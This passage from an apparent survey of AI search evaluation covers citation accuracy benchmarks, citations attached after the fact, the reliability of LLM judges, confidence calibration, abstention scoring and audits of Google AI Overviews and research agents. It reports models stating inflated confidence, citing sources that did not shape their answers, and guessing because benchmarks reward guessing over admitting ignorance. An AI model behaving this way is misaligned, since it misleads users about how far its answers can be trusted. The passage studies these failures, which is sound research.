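
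What Du and colleagues call citation accuracy is precision. They have no recall score, because a statement without a link never enters the count. Instead they report how many supported citations an average report contains. Dividing that number by the accuracy gives a rough idea of how many unsupported ones come with them:

| System, as tested in 2025 | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report (approximate) |
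|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32 | 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 | 12 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8 | 13 |

Gemini's agent produces far more supported citations than the other systems, but also about 25 unsupported ones per report. Longer reports have room for more of both, so the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) recommends publishing output length beside such counts. Rao and colleagues give the benchmark's accuracy range as 78% to 94%, which is correct for the ten systems they kept, but the lowest figure in the full table is 39%.

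The citation quality score in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, is closer to a test of stated authority than of support for the claims. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each of 100 tasks, with about 39 criteria on average. Around five of those concern citations, mainly whether the answer cites the right primary documents. An answer about executive pay could presumably lose marks for citing a newspaper instead of the company's own filing, even if the newspaper article contained the figure.

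Perplexity's best system scored 64.6% on citation quality, and the other companies' systems scored between 42% and 56%. These scores can't be compared with the accuracy figures above. The test was Perplexity's own, and it drew the tasks from its users' requests. However, it sent tasks back for revision when its product completed them too easily, which would tend to put it at a disadvantage.

Scores depended heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, but 50.4% with GPT-5.2. Perplexity's two entries took the top two places under every judge, but the order below them changed. OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 under Gemini and lost to it under the other two judges. A result such as "the best system gets 65% for citations" therefore means little without the name of the judge.

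A research agent can run on a strong model and still cite very little. *DREAM* (2026) evaluated three open-source research agents, and two of them scored 4.78 and 1.03 on citation integrity because they rarely tied a claim to any source. The agent that scored 4.78 ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Citing almost nothing makes a report hard to check, but not necessarily less accurate. The third agent, which ran on GPT-5, had the lowest factuality score of the three, 44.64.

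Citations can also be in the wrong place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of chatbot claims were supported by another page cited in the same answer, but not by the link beside the claim. A strict count marks those citations as failures, though a patient reader could still find the evidence.

That study also has some evidence on whether supported claims are more accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the cited page scored 3.47 for factuality, and claims supported only by a search result that ChatGPT had not cited scored 3.33. Claims that none of the pages supported were less factual. Support is therefore some indication of accuracy, although claims with a supporting citation scored only slightly higher than those whose evidence was left uncited.

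### Citations attached after the fact

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those the system retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have causally influenced the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that seems to fit.

One test of Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, assumes that irrelevant text shouldn't attract a citation. The researchers gave the model five passages per question and recorded which passage it cited for each statement. Then they copied the cited words, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant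 but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on much smaller models and added a control run without the planted words. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. If researchers count any citation of such a passage, the rate without planting is necessarily 100%, so a high rate with planting is uninformative. These earlier citations may account for part of the 55%.

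Khan and Bhuyan found a real effect when they doctored relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, for which the control rate is zero. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved its citation to the doctored passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

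The test is clever, but it can err in both directions. A passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" arguably offers some support for the claim, so a model that cites it might be misreading the passage rather than post-rationalizing. A model that answers from memory and then finds the right article to cite, regardless of the other passages it is given, always passes. The percentages measure how easily a few matching words can change which source a model cites, which is only part of faithfulness.

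Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct final answers. They found no improvement in the faithfulness of the citations, though the experiment could have missed one smaller than about seven percentage points. The lack of a large improvement makes sense because the reward did not depend on whether the agent cited the page it had used.

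Fok and Weld play down faithfulness for a single decision, but developers have more reason to worry about it. If a model answers from memory and then adds links, replacing an out-of-date page in its document collection may not change its answers.

### How good the judges are

Most of these scores rely on a language model to judge whether a page supports a claim. Thakur and colleagues compared such judgments with human ones at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search technology, using 45 sets of answers to 36 questions. GPT-4o and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology each compared a sentence with its first cited passage and rated the support as full, partial or none.

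On 6,742 pairs that the assessors judged from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. That is moderately better than the agreement of about 34% expected if both had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. Agreement was higher, at 72%, on a separate group of questions where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, although some of them may have gone along with it.

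The human labels were also imperfect. Another person re-read a sample of the disagreements from the first group and agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. The assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle of a passage. GPT-4o tended to overlook the end of a long sentence, and it labeled passages as partial support when they only shared a topic with the claim.

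Averages were more dependable than individual labels. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems in similar orders, with a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 would be an identical order. A judge can mislabel many citations and still rank systems correctly. For example, if a judge is right about 80% of good citations and 80% of bad ones, a system with true precision of 90% would score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and a system with 70% would score 62%. The better system still ranks higher, but both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. A more lenient judge would raise both scores. Benchmarks of this kind are therefore more useful for choosing between systems than for estimating how many citations a reader should distrust.

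A judge with 80% accuracy is a realistic assumption, at least when the judge can see the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three language models the same claims with and without the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

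Using a more expensive judge model did not make up for the missing source, even at 10 to 17 times the price of the cheapest. Without the source, a judge can rely only on what it learned in training and on whether the answer sounds good. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had found did not settle the matter. Across three runs, a judge that saw only this cautious-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

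Anyone who asks a second chatbot whether the first one's answer is right has a similar problem, unless the second one looks up the cited pages. Acting on the reply can make the answer worse, as happened when Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the source.

When shown only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. This is encouraging for Ray's proposal to display a quotation beside each claim, provided the software picks the right passage. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set in advance. But showing the judge the source has a large benefit that doesn't depend on those predictions.

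A yes-or-no label for whether a source supports a claim, even if correct, leaves out some of what an expert would check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models can tell if the page cited in a US court document supports the proposition attached to it. A lawyer would also ask whether the cited decision binds the court, how similar the facts are, and whether a later case has overruled it.

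Checking whether a document is still in force requires information from outside the document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four LLM judges a publisher's record of which documents had replaced which. With a correct record, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations to the affected documents than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. This happened even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement. When the researchers marked the record as unverified or incomplete, three judges regained most of their earlier performance, but their earlier false alarms also returned.

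## Tests of stated confidence, stated assumptions and abstention

A voter can check a citation by opening the page, but she can't tell from a single answer whether the system's stated confidence is well calibrated. Researchers test this by asking the system hundreds of questions whose answers they know, having it give a percentage confidence for each answer, and comparing those percentages with how often it was right.

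### Scoring the percentages

A common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 50–59% and 60–69%. For each bin they take the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |c − a|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, c is the average confidence in the bin and a is the share correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, 45 of them correct, and 60% confidence to 40 answers, 24 of them correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first bin and equals it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

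The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = Σ (p − y)² ÷ N

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. A system that always states 50% scores 0.25, however many answers it gets right. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a system gets the best expected score by stating its actual confidence. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer it to expected calibration error (ECE), partly because ECE changes with the number of bins.

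ECE has a more serious weakness, which two invented systems illustrate. Each gets 70 of 100 answers right:

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% on some, 32.5% on the rest | 60 and 40 | 57 and 13 | 0.116 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. System A's Brier score is 0.70 × 0.3² + 0.30 × 0.7² = 0.21. System B's squared errors add up to 57 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² = 2.85 for the 60 confident answers and 13 × 0.675² + 27 × 0.325² = 8.78 for the other 40, so its Brier score, the average over all 100, is 0.116. A reader learns only how often system A is right overall from its percentages, but she can use system B's to see which 60 answers she can probably accept and which 40 to look up.

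Researchers call this ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones discrimination. They often measure it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for system A, which is no better than chance, and 0.86 for system B.

The Brier score has a drawback too, because greater accuracy can lower (improve) it even if stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. In general, a system that always states its overall accuracy, p, scores p(1 − p), which is a useful baseline for any published Brier score.

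### Too sure on hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Across six sets of questions, the models averaged 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

There was a lot of variation around the nine-point gap. All but the smallest models were underconfident on the easy tests, which covered science trivia and reading comprehension. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy does when a test gets harder.

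Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model estimates the age at death and gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. With a one-year margin, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, when the real figure was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, it averaged 80.5%, when the real figure was 92.0%.

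Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE on LifeEval of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The two groups guessed ages about equally well, so nearly all of the difference came from their stated confidence. Claude Haiku 3, for example, claimed 80% confidence but was right 53% of the time.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran a newer set of 15 models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025 and early 2026. Their benchmark, from July 2026, has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question has four options, so somebody who guesses blindly and says 25% each time can expect a score of 0.1875.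 Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was newer than many of the models that beat it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer nearly tied, but Gemini owed most of its good score to knowing the answers. It was right 82.7% of the time, and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given that figure as their confidence on every question, they would have scored 0.143 and 0.208. Knowing which answers were likely to be wrong improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by only 0.04. One volunteer is little evidence about people in general.

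ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That is a lot to rest on two scores that agree to three decimal places. The five models that did worse than blind guessing despite reasonable accuracy are better evidence that the two abilities can come apart. On the unknowable questions, meanwhile, the strongest models erred on the side of caution. They said 25% and were right far more often than that.

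### Results for newer models

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was the last from a major laboratory to include calibration curves. The paper lists about two dozen later releases, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose reports contain no calibration metrics. Readers therefore depend on outside tests for recent models, and these tests tend to be small.

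*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the paper's straightforward items, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those 97 averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Calculated from the published bins, the expected calibration error is about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Claude Fable 5.

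Fable 5 was less well calibrated just below its highest confidence range, where only 13 of the 20 answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right. On items with buried evidence, the accuracy of its most confident answers fell to 88.9%, while its average confidence in them barely changed, to 93.5%. This looks like a mild form of the hard-easy effect.

All the models did worse on a more unusual task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to pick out the answer by a teenage author and state how confident they were. The correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.12 for Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Gemini had tied for first place on ConfidenceBench. A model's good calibration score therefore seems to apply only to the kind of question tested, which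 is the generality problem that reliabilists face with track records.

The largest gap between stated confidence and results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The researchers dropped 13 that were badly stated or already solved. The model then worked on the other 87 for almost three weeks in August 2026.

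The system's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 problems, but it settled nine. Although settling nine is a remarkable mathematical result, the calibration was terrible. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% throughout. Its probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these probabilities to decide which problem to try first while ignoring how high they are.

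Part of this gap may come from listing only the problems that looked most promising. Some will have looked promising only because their estimates were too high, so the estimates on the list will be too high on average even if the forecaster has no general bias. Forecasting success at a future task is also different from judging an existing answer.

### Training models to report confidence

Michael and colleagues suggest that standard training on human ratings may inflate a model's confidence if raters prefer answers that sound assured. Developers can counter this by rewarding the model for honestly reporting its confidence as a percentage. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

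*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that depends on the model's stated confidence p. A correct answer receives 2p − p² and a wrong one receives −p². If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore averages 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.24 if it states 95%. The expected reward also grows with q, so the model still gains by getting more answers right.

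This reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to distinguish somewhat between its correct and incorrect answers, as well as to lower its average confidence. By Guo and colleagues' count, strongly overconfident mistakes fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%.

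They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact, so that software could search for the fact before the model settled on an answer. Wrong answers without a marker received the lowest reward. After training, the system sent 88% of the questions it had got wrong to a search, up from 15%. A confidence percentage at the end of an answer can't guide such a search because it doesn't show which step was doubtful.

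In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward equivalent to the same formula. ECE fell as expected, but AUROC did not rise. The model became more like system A, in that its average confidence was more accurate but its stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

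Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model can learn only from what it tries. Before this training, the three models they examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%. A model that almost always gives 95% rarely learns that a lower figure would have earned a higher reward. They prove that the training signal for a given figure shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model uses it. The hard-easy effect also persisted. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

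Wang and colleagues address this by first giving the model a round of ordinary training on examples with a wide range of confidence percentages. To create the examples, the model answers each question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 30 times out of 50, its correct answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the targets still average 60%. With this preparation, both calibration and discrimination improved under all five reward schemes they tried.

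Both teams relied on a program to mark each answer right or wrong. That is easy for arithmetic and trivia, but much harder for the advice and summaries that people often want from chatbots.

### Perfect calibration and a reader with a hunch

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even if the training succeeded completely, a rational person might still be unable to make the best use of the confidence figures. She usually has an opinion of her own, and calibration is only an average over everyone who sees a given percentage.

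In this invented example, a chatbot states how likely it is that a document counts as voter ID, and each reader already leans toward one answer. Every row covers 100 cases.

| Chatbot's confidence | Reader's own hunch | Documents that count |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 5 |
| 40% | Yes | 75 |
| 60% | No | 85 |
| 60% | Yes | 35 |

The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 documents it rates at 40% count, as do 120 of the 200 it rates at 60%. The readers' hunches are also slightly informative. Readers would do best to accept a document exactly when the chatbot's figure and their hunch conflict, which gives the right decision in 80% of cases.

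No sensible reader would do that, because when she leans towards yes, she would have to accept a document at 40% and reject one at 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to accept something because she or the AI system is more confident in it. Under that assumption, she can be right at most 72.5% of the time here.

They show that infinitely many situations like this exist, but not that they are common. They also show that the problem disappears if the figures are aligned with the reader's own confidence, meaning that claims never become less likely to be true as either the figure or the reader's confidence rises. One way to align them is to calibrate separately for each level of the reader's confidence, which a chatbot could do only if it first asked the reader what she thought.

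Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red. The player then saw an AI system's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess.

Three groups used the same perfectly calibrated AI system, but the researchers controlled which cards players saw. In one group, for any given figure from the AI, players tended to see more red cards when the pile held fewer, so their hunches tended to mislead them, as in the 60% rows of the table. Players whose first guess was the worse bet switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the other two groups than in this one. The rigged cards also changed what players knew, so alignment may not explain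 the whole difference.

A fourth group saw the same misleading cards, but with figures adjusted to suit players' hunches. The adjustment improved results by only about two percentage points. It removed less than half of the worst misalignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer adjustment to help more.

### Making it worthwhile to say "I don't know"

A system that is unsure can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

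Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't properly learned. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its marking scheme can still rank an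 honest admission below a fairly good answer that contains invented facts. Michael and colleagues, who were studying confidence, also discarded 54 replies such as "maybe" because their scoring plan didn't cover them.

The solution that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

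p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer held at 60% has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. One held at 80% has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

A tester can then give the same questions with several thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and the model doesn't have to state any percentages. They want mainstream benchmarks to include it, because a separate hallucination test will have little effect if guessing still raises a model's score everywhere else. Giving the model access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing can still raise the score when the search finds nothing.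 They show that this incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes.

One prominent benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, already scores models on difficult factual questions by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). GPT-6 Astra later led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. In October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy lowered most scores, so the real improvement may be larger.

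Despite its score, Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer more often than not when it doesn't have the right one. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. These figures put Fable 5.2's rate at about 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

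A model that can answer few questions correctly can still easily get a low hallucination rate if it often declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero.

The best balance depends on how much harm an error does. Subtracting one point per error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Under this rule, a cautious model that got 50% right and 2% wrong would score 48, compared with 67 for Fable 5.2. With a threshold of 90%, where each error loses nine points, the same answers would give the cautious model 32 and Fable 5.2 −29, though a model told about the higher penalty might abstain more. For a question about drug doses, the harsher rule seems closer to what a patient would want.

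The hallucination rates that developers report for their own models can depend on how they run the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and a few hours later as 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance.

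### Questions with something missing

These benchmarks assume that each question has one right answer, but the answer to "Do I need photo ID to vote tomorrow?" depends on where the voter lives. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. Their example is a person who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) lists five kinds of question that a model shouldn't simply answer: those with no settled answer, those that lack a key detail, those whose aim is unclear, those that rest on a false premise, and those that depend on personal opinion. When a model fails to abstain, the paper treats its response as an answer to a different question from the one the user meant. If a chatbot just said "yes" to the voter in Cardiff, that would be a correct answer to "Do voters in England need photo ID?" If it also stated its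 assumption, she could tell which question it had answered.

Abstaining is often the wrong response to a missing detail. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives more useful criteria for when a model should answer, abstain or ask. If the question is clear, the model should answer if it knows the answer and abstain if it doesn't. It should ask when the user could settle the matter by saying what they meant, without needing to know the answer. For example, it can ask a voter where she lives, but there is no point in asking her whether polling staff accept an expired passport, because she can't say.

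A model can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to vague requests into three categories: stating an assumption, asking a question, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. Other tests have no separate category for stated assumptions. The marking scheme in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts a request for clarification or an answer that covers several perspectives, and rejects a single answer with no caveats. "Assuming that you live in England, yes" falls somewhere between the two. A model that states its assumptions could therefore do well on one test and badly on another.

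*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer it, they almost always answer without asking for clarification. Claude models were the most likely to ask, but did so less often when they had retrieved passages to work from.

The drop was steeper for unambiguous questions, where asking for clarification would only waste the user's time, so some of it is an improvement. It could still cause problems for chatbots that search the web. If the first page they find gives the rules for England, the question may look settled when it isn't.

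Michael and colleagues found reasoning models better calibrated than chat models. But AbstentionBench, a 2025 set of unanswerable questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite, showed that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining. Both findings can be true because a calibration test requires the model to give a percentage, while an abstention test checks whether it raises a doubt without being asked. The length of the reasoning may also matter. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that rewarding efficient reasoning led to more abstention when details were missing. Perhaps a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to fill in the missing details itself.

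A model can also lose track of a detail during a conversation. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* argues that calibration gets worse in long exchanges, because a model's confidence stays high while it keeps track of earlier messages less reliably. A voter who mentioned Cardiff fifty messages ago may get the voting rules for England instead of Wales, and she will notice the error sooner if the answer names the country.

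A hidden assumption also makes a confidence figure ambiguous. Suppose that 85% of the people who ask about photo ID live in England, and that "yes" is right for 98% of them and wrong for everyone else (the figures are invented). If a chatbot doesn't know where the reader lives, "Yes, 98%" is far too confident, because "yes" is right for only 83% of everyone who asks. "Yes, 83%" is calibrated overall, but too low for readers in England and far too high for those in Wales. "If you live in England, yes, 98%" is accurate for both, and the reader in Cardiff can see that it doesn't apply to her.

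## Audits of AI products on the market

Most of the tests so far used questions researchers had prepared, and often models they ran themselves, but voters use finished products. The company behind each product chooses the search engine, the hidden instructions and how links appear, and can change any of them overnight. An audit systematically checks the answers such a product gives. Auditors usually work from outside, submitting questions to the public website and saving the answers.

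### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google puts an AI Overview, a generated summary with links, above the ordinary results for some searches. Google says that more than 2 billion people see these summaries and that they are less prone to hallucination than other products built on language models.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested whether the pages cited in Google's AI summaries support what the summaries say. They ran 55,393 trending US searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them returned a summary. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then checked 98,020 claims from the summaries against the cited pages.

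| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
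| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims before rounding. A reader can't confirm these claims from the links, though they may be true. AXS, for example, may well sell Coachella tickets. The test was also lenient about where the links were, because a claim could be supported by any page cited in the overview.

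The 11% could be too high because the software didn't read social media posts, which many overviews cite. If every contradicted or unmentioned claim in those overviews had support in an unread post, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims may also inflate the rate, because Google takes temperatures from a live feed and the forecast page had often changed by the time the software saved it. The climate category, which is mostly weather, had 128 overviews. At roughly 13 claims each, with about half failing, the category would account for slightly less than one of the 11 percentage points.

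It could also be too low. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, but the sample had 20 verdicts of each kind, so it included only 20 of the 82,933 claims that Grok had called clearly supported. That is too few to show how many of those verdicts were wrong.

The share of supported claims was highest in health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%), where mistakes can do real harm. Google showed an overview for only 7.5% of political searches, compared with 26.6% of health searches. Leaving out the overview is a kind of abstention that loses the reader little, because the ordinary links still appear.

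### Eight measures for AI search and research agents

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine products, including research agents as well as ordinary AI search, using 303 questions. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of controversies. The results date from 27 August 2025.

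The audit's eight measures are based on an earlier study of what frustrated people about these products. Three concern the text: whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side, whether a one-sided answer also sounds very confident, and what share of the answer's statements are relevant. Another three concern the sources: how many the answer lists but never cites, how many relevant statements have no support in any listed source, and how many sources the answer needs once redundant ones are removed.

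The last two metrics are citation accuracy, which is the same as citation precision, and citation thoroughness, which is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes. If three of the listed pages support a claim and the answer cites one of them, its thoroughness for that claim is one-third.

| Product | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
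|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

The abstract gives citation accuracy as 40–80%, but GPT-5's ordinary web search scored only 31.4%. The lower end of the range may come from Gemini's agent, which is listed at 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in its table. The three other search products, from You.com, Bing and Perplexity, scored between 40% and 68%.

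Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's agent wrote about 30 statements per answer with about six citations, so at 58% citation accuracy, about three or four citations per answer were accurate. But only about seven of the 30 statements counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, there was only about one supported relevant statement for every five answers. Either most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the audit considered irrelevant, or one of the figures is wrong. GPT-5's agent also scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures.

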